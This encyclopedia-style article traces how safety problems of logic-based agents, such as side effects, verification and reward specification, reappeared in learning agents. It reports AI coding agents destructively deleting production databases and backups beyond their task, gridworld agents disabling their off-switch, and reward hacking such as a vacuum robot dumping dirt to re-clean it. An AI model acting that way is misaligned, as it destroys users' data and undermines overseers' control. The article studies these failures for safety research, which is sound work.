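# Safety problems of logic-based agents that returned in learning-based AI

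## Agents built from logic and agents that learn

Logic-based agents are computer programs that choose actions by reasoning over explicit symbolic statements about the world and their goals. They were a major line of research in artificial intelligence (AI) from the 1980s to the 2000s, and the people who built them studied how to state what an agent must not do, how to prove that it complies, and how to read its reasons. Learning-based agents, whose behaviour comes mainly from a trained neural network, now dominate the field. A neural network holds no explicit statements to check, so the earlier answers stopped applying directly. Researchers have since returned to many of these safety questions under names such as side effects, reward specification, interpretability and guaranteed safe AI.

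The shift from logic-based agents to learning agents took about forty years. Expert systems, which succeeded commercially in the early 1980s, stored a specialist's knowledge as a long list of if-then rules. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, recounts what followed among agent researchers. By the late 1980s purely symbolic agents had proved slow and fragile in changing surroundings, and some roboticists had turned to simple reflexes with no internal model of the world. In the 1990s the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture combined explicit reasoning with reasonably quick reactions. After 2012 deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, overtook hand-written rules in image recognition, then in games and language. In 2023 developers began to build large language models (LLMs), networks trained to predict text, into programs such as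 AutoGPT that pursue a goal over many steps.

### How a BDI agent works

A BDI agent keeps three stores of data. Its beliefs are its information about the world, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are the goals it might pursue, and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing now and the steps it has adopted to reach them. The terms come from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that intentions play a part in human reasoning that beliefs and desires alone cannot explain.

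*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) gives a practical reason for building agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. Its example is OASIS, an air-traffic program then on trial at Sydney airport. OASIS ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft. Such a program needs beliefs because no single sensor reading shows the whole wind field. It needs desires because controllers have several goals at once, some of which conflict. It needs intentions because the world changes while the program computes. Recomputing the best landing sequence at every gust would use up the time available for acting, but following the original sequence regardless would eventually fail. A stored intention lets the program keep following its current plan until something important changes.

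What the agent does about its goals depends on rules that a programmer has written. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, give a small one:

| Goal | Beliefs that must hold | Steps to take |
|---|---|---|
| Eat | It has money; it has no food | Adopt the goal of reaching the shop; buy food; adopt the goal of getting home; eat; record the belief that it has eaten |

In each cycle of its loop, the agent takes in new events, lists the rules whose goal and conditions fit, selects among them, adds the chosen steps to its intentions and carries out the next one. Then it drops any goal that it has achieved or that has become impossible. An engineer who wants to know why the agent is going to the shop can look up the goal "eat" in one store and the beliefs about money and food in another.

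BDI also exists as a mathematical theory, in which belief, desire and intention are logical operators with their own axioms. Rao (1996) admitted a large gap between this theory and the working systems. Reasoning in the full logic was too complex, so programmers stored beliefs, desires and intentions as plain data. Rao and Georgeff had already restricted beliefs to simple facts about the present, with no "or" and no "if", because a general theorem prover might take unlimited time to decide on an action. The gap matters for safety because a theorem about the idealised agent may not hold for the program.

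### "Always", "eventually" and the search for a violation

To prove anything about such an agent, its designers need a language for describing behaviour over time. Temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed using for computer programs in 1977, adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Its two main operators are "always", written G, and "eventually", written F. A safety property has the form G ¬bad, meaning that the bad thing never happens. A liveness property has the form F goal, meaning that the good thing happens at some moment. The order of the operators matters when they are combined, since "always eventually" means that something keeps recurring forever, while "eventually always" means that from some moment on it holds permanently.

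A third operator, "until" (U), expresses order in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* gives an example from message-passing: G(Sent → (¬MarkedSent U AckReturned)). This means that whenever the program sends a message, an acknowledgement eventually returns, and the program does not mark the message as sent until then. A finite recording of a run can show that a safety property failed, but it cannot show that a liveness property failed, because "eventually" sets no deadline and the required event might still happen later.

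Model checking avoids this problem by examining the system itself instead of recordings of it. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis with a colleague in France, devised it independently in the early 1980s. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) describes how the engineer supplies a finite graph of the system's states and the possible moves between them, together with a formula in temporal logic. For a safety property, the checker visits every state the system can reach and looks for a bad one. To test whether an outcome is inevitable, it marks the states where the outcome already holds, then marks every state whose possible moves all lead to marked states, and repeats until it can mark no more. The outcome is inevitable if the starting state ends up marked. The graph is finite, so the procedure always stops. When the property fails, most checkers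 return a counterexample, which is a path through the graph that violates the property.

A programmer might require that the shopping agent never buy food while believing that it has some. The agent's rule applies only when it believes it has none, but doesn't make it recheck that belief before buying. If the model of the environment allows a neighbour to hand over a sandwich on the way to the shop, the agent would update its beliefs and buy food anyway. A model checker would return that path, and the programmer would add a second check at the counter.

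The method's weakness is that the number of states multiplies with each added agent. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2011; first published in 2000) gives an example with two planetary rovers and a lander. Each rover has two states and the lander three, so the team has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states. Ten more two-state rovers would raise that to 12,288. Clarke and colleagues estimate that states can comfortably be listed one by one up to around a million. Techniques that store sets of states compactly can handle far more, and Gordon cites a system with 10^120 states as one of the largest checked by then.

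### Agents that learn

A learning-based agent acquires its behaviour through training, so no programmer writes the rule about the shop. Training adjusts the weights of a neural network, often billions of numbers, until its outputs score well on examples or on a reward function, which gives the agent a numerical score to maximise. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write the resulting behaviour as a policy π, a function with weights θ that takes a situation and gives an action. For agents built on language models, they add a second component, the harness, which is ordinary program code that assembles the text the model receives, processes its answers, calls tools such as a web browser, keeps track of the task and repeats these steps.

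A modern agent is thus still partly a conventional program, and engineers can in principle examine that part with the old methods. But the choice of action comes from the model's weights, which contain no entry labelled "has food" and no list of rules showing why the model selected one tool over another. Fisher and colleagues made the same complaint about neural networks in 2013, calling the reasons for such systems' actions "often quite opaque". *Contemporary Agent Technology*, a 2025 comparison of the two traditions, discusses whether a language model can really believe or desire anything, or only simulates doing so. An engineer checking a requirement has the narrower problem that, even if something in the network acts as a belief, no programmer defined and named it.

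In exchange, developers got generality. Botti contrasts a BDI agent, which has only a fixed library of plans, with a language model that can break an arbitrary instruction into steps. The shopping agent cannot handle a request to plan a dinner for a guest with a nut allergy, but a language-model agent will attempt it. Accepting arbitrary instructions also exposes the agent to inputs that no designer listed. Van Duijn and colleagues describe such agents as less deterministic and less predictable than traditional programs, and add that the agents make mistakes and invent facts.

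### Verification and validity

A proof can show that an agent, whether built from logic or learned, meets its specification, a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check against. It cannot show that meeting the specification gives people what they want. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), a research agenda that grew out of a 2015 conference, uses phrases from software engineering to distinguish the first problem, verification ("Did I build the system right?"), from the second, validity ("Did I build the right system?").

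They also give the form of a verification theorem: if the environment satisfies assumption φ, then behaviour satisfies requirement ψ. Rao and Georgeff had claimed much the same in 1995, writing that engineers who know how the environment changes and what behaviour they expect can specify and verify agents that show all and only that behaviour. Rao and Georgeff thus treated both φ and ψ as already known.

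Even if a theorem of this form is correct, the agent can still do harm, because the condition φ may be false. Suppose the engineer proves that if nobody gives the shopping agent food on the way, it never buys food while believing it has some. If the neighbour then gives it the sandwich, the theorem is still true, but it can no longer be used to predict what the agent will do.

The requirement ψ can also cause harm. Suppose ψ requires that whenever the agent has the goal of eating, it eventually records the belief that it has eaten. The rule in the table can meet this requirement, but so can a rule whose only step is to write "eaten" into the belief store, without the agent eating anything. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container onto the floor, it will clean up the same dirt repeatedly.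 The requirement should have been about the state of the floor. They also note that the two kinds of failure can combine, when a requirement that is harmless under φ becomes harmful once φ fails.

No further proof can close this gap, because verifying a specification would require a formal definition of "desirable" to compare it with, and none exists. A proof is still useful because it leaves people with two statements to read and argue about, φ and ψ, instead of thousands of lines of code. How useful it is depends on how short those statements are. They may fit on a page for an agent with a dozen states, but nobody has written either one in full for an agent with access to the open internet.

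### Four assumptions behind the classical results

Logic-based agents were open to proof because their designers could assume four things about them, and learning puts pressure on each.

The most basic feature of logic-based agents was their use of explicit symbols. A requirement about the belief "has food" can be checked because the program stores an item of that name. In a neural network, the same requirement can't be checked until someone works out which pattern of numbers, if any, corresponds to that belief. Requirements on outward behaviour carry over better, but they also need definitions, and nobody knows how to write "pedestrian" as a formula over the pixels of a camera image.

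Designers also relied on a finite set of decision states. Fisher and colleagues point out that a BDI agent rarely acts on the exact value of a sensor. A lower-level controller signals whether a threshold has been crossed, and the agent chooses among a modest number of discrete situations. A language model's inputs are also finite, but a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces allows about 10^4,699 texts of a thousand pieces. Compact storage made 10^120 states manageable by exploiting regularities in the systems under test, but training does not aim to produce such regularities.

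Designers also assumed that they knew what an agent's actions would do. Weld and Etzioni wanted planning programs to respect constraints such as never deleting a file that has no backup. In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), they explicitly assumed that the agent starts with complete and correct information, nothing else changes the world, and every action has a fully predictable result. This was an idealisation even then. OASIS had to cope with wind, so Rao and Georgeff allowed an action several possible outcomes. Both approaches need a designer who can list the outcomes, and nobody can do that for an agent that runs code it has just written or sends email to strangers.

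Finally, the program stayed fixed between the proof and its use. Gordon recognised early that if an agent modifies its own plan after engineers have checked it, the old result may no longer hold, so the agent must check again after each change. Learning does not always break this assumption, because a network with frozen weights is a fixed program. But developers retrain their models, and a language model's behaviour also shifts with the examples and feedback in its input, even when its weights stay the same.

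The four assumptions can fail separately, and engineers can sometimes restore one. For example, if a language-model agent can run only three commands on a test machine, engineers can list the effects of its actions, even though they still can't read its reasons.

### When an old problem counts as revived

Similar vocabulary is weak evidence that a problem has returned. Botti argues that "agentic AI" is largely a new label for what researchers have long called intelligent agents, because both act autonomously, respond to their surroundings, pursue goals and communicate. They do share these features, but the concept of an agent is so broad that Botti can illustrate it with a thermostat. Showing that a safety problem has returned requires a closer comparison, which can be made with three tests.

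One test of whether an old problem has returned is whether its logical structure stays the same when the old terms are replaced with modern counterparts, such as a formula with a reward function or a stored belief with a pattern of activity in a network. The structure is the same if the designer is still given the same kind of thing, still seeks the same kind of thing, and the same event still counts as failure. The agent that writes "eaten" without eating and the vacuum cleaner that recycles its dirt pass this test, because in both cases the requirement specifies a stand-in for what people want and the agent delivers the stand-in. A theorem prover that takes too long to choose an action and a network that takes months to train do not pass, because the network may choose in an instant once trained.

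Another test is to check which of the four assumptions failed. If none did, the classical solution should still work, and the problem has been neglected even though the literature already contains an answer. If one failed, the parts of the old method that don't depend on it may still work. If all four failed, only the question may carry over.

The remaining test is whether later authors cite the earlier work. This shows whether they inherited the problem or rediscovered it, but not whether it is the same problem, since people can run into an old problem without having read about it. Russell and colleagues cite Weld and Etzioni, as well as a 2013 paper on verifying BDI agents.

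## Harm as an unrequested change to the world

A program can carry out an order exactly and still do damage. Weld and Etzioni opened their 1994 paper with two such cases. A construction robot fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A software agent brings disk use below 90%, as its user asked, by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. The harm in each case is a side effect, a change to the world that the task did not call for.

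The obvious remedies were too slow for the planning programs of the time. A designer could score every state by how good it is, but the planner would then have to find the best plan instead of any acceptable one, which in the worst case means examining every possible plan. Proving in a general temporal logic that each action is harmless was also intractable. Weld and Etzioni settled for two narrower constraints that an ordinary planner could check as it built a plan.

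### Two constraints and their priority

Let W₀ describe the world when the agent receives its command, Wⱼ the world after its j-th action, and Wₙ the world after its last action. Let C be a logical sentence, such as "this file is compressed".

- **dont-disturb(C):** if C holds in W₀, then C holds in Wⱼ for every j from 1 to n.
- **restore(C):** if C holds in W₀, then C holds in Wₙ, unless the goal itself requires C to be false.

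When C contains a variable, such as "any file f", the condition applies to each file separately. Under restore, the agent may uncompress a file to read it, as long as it compresses the file again before it finishes. Under dont-disturb, the agent must not violate the condition, even temporarily.

The user's goal ranks below dont-disturb constraints and above restore constraints. If the agent can free disk space only by deleting valuable files, it must refuse the order. If it can finish a job only by leaving one file uncompressed, it finishes the job and leaves the file uncompressed. Weld and Etzioni called an agent safe if it respects every dont-disturb constraint, and tidy if it respects every restore constraint.

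Both conditions begin with "if C holds in W₀", so they protect only what is true at the start. Suppose C states that a colleague's files are unreadable to others. If one of them is already readable, the agent doesn't have to fix it and only has to avoid exposing more. As a result, no list of dont-disturb constraints can contradict itself. A user could protect both a fact and its opposite, and the agent would comply by leaving that fact unchanged. By contrast, no program can decide in every case whether a list of ordinary rules about what must be true is consistent.

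### Freeing disk space without losing a paper

In the disk example, the user's constraint covers every f: either f is on tape, or f still exists as a file.

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

To free space, the planner considers deleting paper.tex. The command's listed effects include that paper.tex no longer exists as a file. The planner works out that this effect would break the constraint whenever paper.tex is not on tape. Because the file is not on tape, the planner tries four repairs.

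| Repair | When the planner can use it | In the disk example |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start, so the action does no new damage | Unavailable, because paper.tex exists |
| Confront | The effect occurs only under some condition, which the planner can make false beforehand | Unavailable, because deletion always removes the file |
| Evade | The planner can make the constraint hold after the action in some other way | Copy paper.tex to tape, then delete it |
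| Refuse | Always | Leave out the deletion and look for space elsewhere |

If the agent cannot archive the file and nothing else frees enough space, it declines the order.

The check takes little computation. Its running time grows in proportion to e × c, where e is the number of effects in the action's description and c is the number of basic statements in the constraint, once the planner has put it into a standard form. With five effects and a two-part constraint, that is around ten comparisons. The effect on total planning time is harder to predict. Each refusal removes an option, which can speed up planning, but it can also make the planner search much deeper for a safe plan, or search forever.

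For restore, the planner works in two phases. It finds a safe plan for the goal, then goes through that plan and adds a cleanup goal for each mess. To print a compressed file, it would uncompress the file, print it and compress it again. Cleaning can make new messes, as when wiping a counter drops crumbs on a clean floor, so the planner checks the cleanup actions too. It doesn't always find the tidiest plan, because if it picked an action with an irreversible mess in the first phase, it never goes back to try a cleaner one. Weld and Etzioni hadn't run into this problem in the cases they investigated, and explained that most actions in software and kitchens are easy to reverse.

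Besides complete information, predictable effects and no other cause of change, all of this required each action's description to list every fact that the action changes, including indirect consequences. For example, the description of lifting one block off another had to state that the lower block is now clear. The planner could find side effects quickly because a person had already done the laborious work of writing them down.

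### The frame problem

A list of what an action changes doesn't specify what stays the same. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969, and it became known as the frame problem. A program given only the statement that painting a door turns it blue can't deduce that the window is still open. A programmer could add that painting doors doesn't move windows, but a hundred actions and a thousand facts could require nearly 100,000 such statements. Planning programs commonly avoid them by treating any fact the description doesn't mention as unchanged, by convention.

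The frame problem came up again in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which listed avoiding negative side effects as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. Its example is a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and knocks over a vase of water in its path because that is quicker. The designer can subtract reward for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such disruption. The reward function gives no value to anything it leaves out, so the agent will sacrifice those things for a tiny gain. In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues remark that this "seems related to the frame problem". *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) explains that both problems require someone to consider everything an action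 should leave alone.

The two problems share that endless list, but the frame problem concerns prediction, while the side-effects problem concerns what people want. A program that solved the frame problem perfectly would predict that its route breaks the vase and leaves the window open, but would still have no reason to take another route. Weld and Etzioni's planner got its predictions from hand-written descriptions of actions, and it still needed the user to state which changes were harmful. Their 1994 paper is therefore a closer ancestor of the modern side-effects problem than the frame problem is.

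### From a list of constraints to a penalty

Learning researchers wanted to do without the user's list. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, cite Weld and Etzioni's constraints as an example of an approach that is labour-intensive, brittle and unlikely to scale. Between 2018 and 2020 several groups tried to replace the list with a general measure of impact, which they subtracted from the agent's reward:

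r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. In this form, dont-disturb no longer has strict priority, since a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty. This trade-off is partly deliberate. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, and with a suitable β, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking them, but saving a few seconds by walking through a vase isn't worth the penalty for breaking it. Weld and Etzioni used the omelette example in 1994 to ask how many eggs an agent may use up, a question they couldn't answer efficiently.

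*Relative reachability* was an early version of d. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps the trip takes and γ is a number no greater than 1. With γ below 1, reachability is close to 1 for a short trip and 0 for an impossible one. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states s in the set S:

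d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so the penalty rises even if no one mentioned vases. Because the penalty averages over all states, it also depends on the amount of damage. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, gives the maximum penalty to any irreversible action, so breaking one vase is penalized as much as breaking a hundred.

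In a small grid world from Leike and colleagues' collection, the agent must push a box out of its way, either down into a corner, which is quicker, or to the right, where it can still push the box back. Strictly, both moves are irreversible, because even after the push to the right the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The agent pushed the box into the corner with the simpler measure but took the longer route with relative reachability.

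*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaced states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the agent a set of extra reward functions Rᵢ that had nothing to do with its task. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the best total score the agent could still obtain on Rᵢ after taking action a in state s. The penalty adds up how much an action changes these scores compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

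PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

SCALE(s) is the sum of the scores after doing nothing, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to achieve almost anything, and a penalty for losses alone would not apply.

Surprisingly, the extra reward functions worked even when Turner and colleagues generated them at random. They normally used 30, but found that five were enough. A version of AUP that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world passed all five of their tests, while relative reachability passed three. A version that learned without a model still disabled its off-switch, because the damage from that action appears only later. With λ above 1, this model-free agent never reached its goal.

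The grid worlds in these first tests of AUP had only dozens of states. Relative reachability in its exact form compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged is impractical in anything more complex than a grid world. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reported the first serious test at a larger scale. It used SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of living cells grow and die by themselves, and measured side effects by counting disturbances to green cells, which the reward ignored. AUP needed only one extra reward function, which a small network derived from random exploration. On the task with the most spontaneous change, AUP caused 39% as many side effects as an ordinary agent and collected 111% as much reward. Results were weaker on other tasks. On one, AUP caused three quarters as many side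 effects as the ordinary agent, and on another it caused 63% as many while earning less reward.

The *future-task method*, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020, starts from a reason for caring about side effects: people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. An agent that has broken a vase can no longer put flowers in it. The method adds a bonus for the tasks that remain possible:

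r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ*(s)

F(i) is the probability of future task i, which is to reach a particular state, and Vᵢ*(s) is the best value the agent could obtain on that task starting from s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. The exact method eliminated side effects on three levels, which featured a vase, a box and a two-box puzzle. An ordinary agent caused one, one and two side effects per episode respectively, and a bonus for being able to return to the start helped only with the vase. The exact method ran out of memory on a three-box puzzle, where a neural-network approximation cut side effects from three per episode to about one.

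### A vase that someone else is about to break

All of these penalties need a baseline, and choosing one is harder when people share the agent's environment. The simplest choice is the starting state. Amodei and colleagues note that this has some justification, because the way people have arranged a room tends to reflect what they want. They also note that an agent penalized for every departure from the starting state will resist changes that people make. The alternative is to compare the actual state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, either since the beginning or at the latest step.

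If a vase is about to break for reasons unrelated to the agent, the agent's behaviour depends on which baseline is used. The baselines also lead to different behaviour if the agent's task is to rescue the vase.

| Baseline | The vase is not part of the task | The task is to rescue the vase |
|---|---|---|
| State when the command arrives, as in the 1994 planner | The agent checks only its own actions and lets the vase break | The agent rescues the vase |
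| Starting state, with a penalty | The agent has an incentive to stop the breakage | The agent rescues the vase |
| No action since the beginning | The agent lets the vase break | The agent rescues the vase, collects its reward and may put the vase back to break |
| No action at the latest step | The agent lets the vase break | The agent rescues the vase and leaves it safe |

The 1994 planner and the starting-state penalty both use the initial state of the world as their baseline, but they behave differently because the planner checks only the effects of its own actions. Weld and Etzioni's definitions don't separate those effects from other changes. If Wⱼ is the real world after the agent's j-th action, a vase that someone else breaks violates dont-disturb however careful the agent was, so an agent that must satisfy the definition has to stop other people from breaking vases. The definition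 and the planner agreed because Weld and Etzioni assumed that only the agent changes the world.

Krakovna and colleagues tested both kinds of failure in 2018. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. When relative reachability or attainable utility was measured from the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt, although this did not help it reach its goal sooner. Both inaction baselines prevented this. In another grid world, a vase would break when it reached the end of the belt, and the agent earned a reward for removing it. When the penalty compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted, the intact vase counted as a deviation at every later step. Under most versions of this penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Comparing the world only with the result of inaction at the latest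 step removed the incentive to put the vase back.

Experiments in SafeLife showed a similar problem with comparing the world to its starting state. Turner and colleagues tested an agent that was penalized for any difference from that state. It often caused fewer side effects than AUP when nothing changed by itself, but when new cells kept appearing, it wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

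The latest-step baseline can leave an agent with no incentive to prevent delayed harm from its own earlier actions. In Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 example, an agent opens the front door to go to the store, and if the door stays open, wind will knock over a vase inside. A penalty based on a forecast of later effects can discourage the agent from opening the door. But once the door is open, inaction would also lead to a broken vase, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. The future-task method therefore goes back to comparing with inaction since the beginning. It gives no credit for keeping a task possible if that task would have become impossible anyway, and Krakovna and colleagues proved that in a predictable world this removes any incentive to interfere. Their experiments did not include the conveyor belt test, in which the same baseline had led agents to put a vase back on the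 belt.

Weld and Etzioni had foreseen the sushi problem, which arises because a starting-state penalty in effect tells the agent to clean up after everyone. They considered adding a name to each constraint to specify whether the agent should clean up after itself, after a named person such as Sam, or after everyone. They saw that the agent has no record of other people's goals, so it might undo what they were trying to achieve. It also can't tell when a person has finished, so it might clear away work in progress. They expected users to find an agent that guards them against their own mistakes "extremely annoying".

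This is a revival in the sense defined earlier, because the designer still has a task and a description of an acceptable world, wants the task done without other damage, and counts an unrequested change as failure. Two of the old assumptions no longer hold, since a neural network has no stored fact called "vase" to protect and the agent is no longer the only cause of change. The penalties were an attempt to make up for the loss of the explicit list. They did less to handle changes caused by other people, because comparing states cannot show whether the person holding the vase is about to drop it by accident or throw it away on purpose.

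### Deleted files and databases in 2026

Language-model agents have now caused the kind of harm described in the disk example. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms, along with its backups. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this with a single call to the company's cloud provider. Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent had met a mismatch in login credentials during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. PocketOS still had a three-month-old backup and rebuilt later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

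When the founder asked for an explanation, the model answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and hadn't checked. A model's account of its own actions is weak evidence of their cause, but it is clear that the backups were on the volume the agent deleted. Weld and Etzioni's constraint that every file be either on tape or still in place would have prevented the deletion only if someone had listed the loss of the backups among the effects of deleting a volume. Otherwise the planner, which assumes that the listed effects are complete, would have found a backup on record and wrongly treated the deletion as safe.

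Press accounts of other cases are often tentative. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes the alleged loss of a developer's work, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the reported loss of a television season's finished edit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses a broader collection of 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files. Overwriting or otherwise writing to files accounted for 44% of them, deletion for 39% and leaked secrets for 17%. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Because the collection consists of reported failures, it can't show how often such failures happen.

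The restore constraint of 1994 defined a tidy agent as one that put things back as they were before it began. The word "tidy" in a request gives an agent no such reference point, so the agent has to guess what the user wants to keep. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) rewrote harmless requests until agents did damage. In 100 of the rewritten requests, or 22.9%, wording such as "clean", "tidy" or "minimal" led agents to treat source files and backups as clutter and delete them.

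Benchmarks published in autumn 2026 try to measure how often a completed task hides a side effect. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a set of permitted changes, and the side effects were whatever changes the agent made outside that set:

side effects = changes made − (changes explicitly authorised ∪ routine bookkeeping)

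This reverses Weld and Etzioni's list, which named what an agent must not change and allowed everything else. It also avoids the baseline problem, because the test examines the agent's own recorded actions and doesn't count a vase that somebody else breaks. Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, such as forwarding an email when two messages fit the description. For these requests, any change before asking the user counted as a violation, and agents made one 38.8% of the time. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the runs that achieved the goal also included an unauthorised change.

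*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher figures for coding agents. In one task, the user asks for a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. The agent meets the request by emptying the second file. Across 150 tasks, four models including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed 95% on average, but only 37% without the harm being tested for. These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which a weaker agent had already succeeded and done damage. Human reviewers also rejected 16% of a sample of 25 tasks as invalid. The results do show that such failures carry over from weaker models to stronger ones, and that checking only whether the task is complete would miss them.

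Impact penalties appear to have stayed in research, with no public sign of them in the commercial agents involved in these incidents. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to language-model agents by replacing its Q-functions, which are hard to compute, with scores from other evaluators such as smaller models, and by adjusting λ as the agent works. The remedies that followed the PocketOS loss were more ordinary. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* says that the safety rules in the agent's prompt were not enforceable limits, and calls for restrictions in the cloud service itself, alongside the runtime monitors that other engineers place between an agent and its tools. Access credentials that don't permit deletion work much like a dont-disturb constraint, because no reward for finishing the task can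 outweigh them, but someone still has to decide in advance what the agent must not delete.

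## Stating goals as formulas and as rewards

An agent can leave every vase and backup intact and still fail its user, because someone stated the task itself badly. Logic-based planners receive a task as a goal, a condition to make true, such as clean(A) ∧ clean(B) for a floor with two squares. The goal sorts plans into those that work and those that don't, and the planner may return the first working plan it finds. A learning agent usually receives a reward function instead, and training searches for the policy π with the highest expected total:

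J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. No total is high enough to end the search, since a policy worth 501 is better than one worth 500. Settling for any acceptable result is usually called satisficing. How much damage a badly stated task can do depends heavily on whether the agent satisfices or maximises.

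### A vacuum cleaner rewarded for dirt

Russell and Norvig (1995) gave an early version of the vacuum-cleaner example in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook. They considered judging the robot by how much dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift, and warned in a footnote that a clever agent would then bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. University of Washington course slides use the simpler trick already described, in which the robot dumps its dirt and cleans it up again.

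Suppose both squares start dirty, the robot earns one point for each square it cleans, and the shift lasts 1,000 moves. A robot working as intended cleans one square, moves to the other and cleans it. This earns 2 points in three moves and leaves no dirt to clean. A robot that then alternates between dumping dirt and sucking it up earns another 498 points in the remaining 997 moves. Training that searches for the highest total will favour the second behaviour if the search ever finds it.

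A planner could use the same faulty measure without anyone noticing the fault. If its goal is to score at least 2 points, the shortest plan cleans the floor without any dumping. If its goal is to score at least 3, no plan can succeed without dumping, so a planner that can dump will do so. Satisficing therefore hides the mistake only while the agent can reach the threshold without dumping. Maximising in effect raises the threshold to the highest score the agent can find, and here it can't get close to that score without dumping.

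The Washington slides mention a large penalty for dumping as a possibility, which would close this loophole but not others. Slides from Drake University give a more general rule, which is to reward the outcome people want rather than the behaviour that should produce it. If the agent earns one point per clean square per time step and loses one for each move, dumping lowers its score. Russell and Norvig had also wanted to measure how clean the floor is, but remarked that this is harder than weighing dirt.

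The robot learns about the floor only through its sensors, which gives it another way to cheat. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. They also describe an office robot whose use of bleach normally rises with the amount of cleaning it does. If it is rewarded for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a good measure tends to stop being one when it becomes a target. One remedy they suggest, a cap on total reward, is a step back towards satisficing. They concede that a cap would not help with the robot that closes its eyes, because it can still reach any cap that it could reach by cleaning.

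### When a proxy is safe to maximise

These examples leave open whether a careful designer could find a simplified reward that is always safe to maximise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the question a precise form. They compare two reward functions, a true one that scores what people want and a proxy on which developers train the agent. Writing J₁ for a policy's true score and J₂ for its proxy score, the pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

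J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from π′ to π would look like progress on the proxy while making things worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (1 point) above cleaning the other two rooms (0 points), while the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen, no two sets of rooms produce such a reversal, so leaving something out is sometimes harmless. But a change in the true values can make an unhackable proxy hackable. A proxy that gives 1 point for every room is unhackable when the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if the kitchen's true value rises to 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

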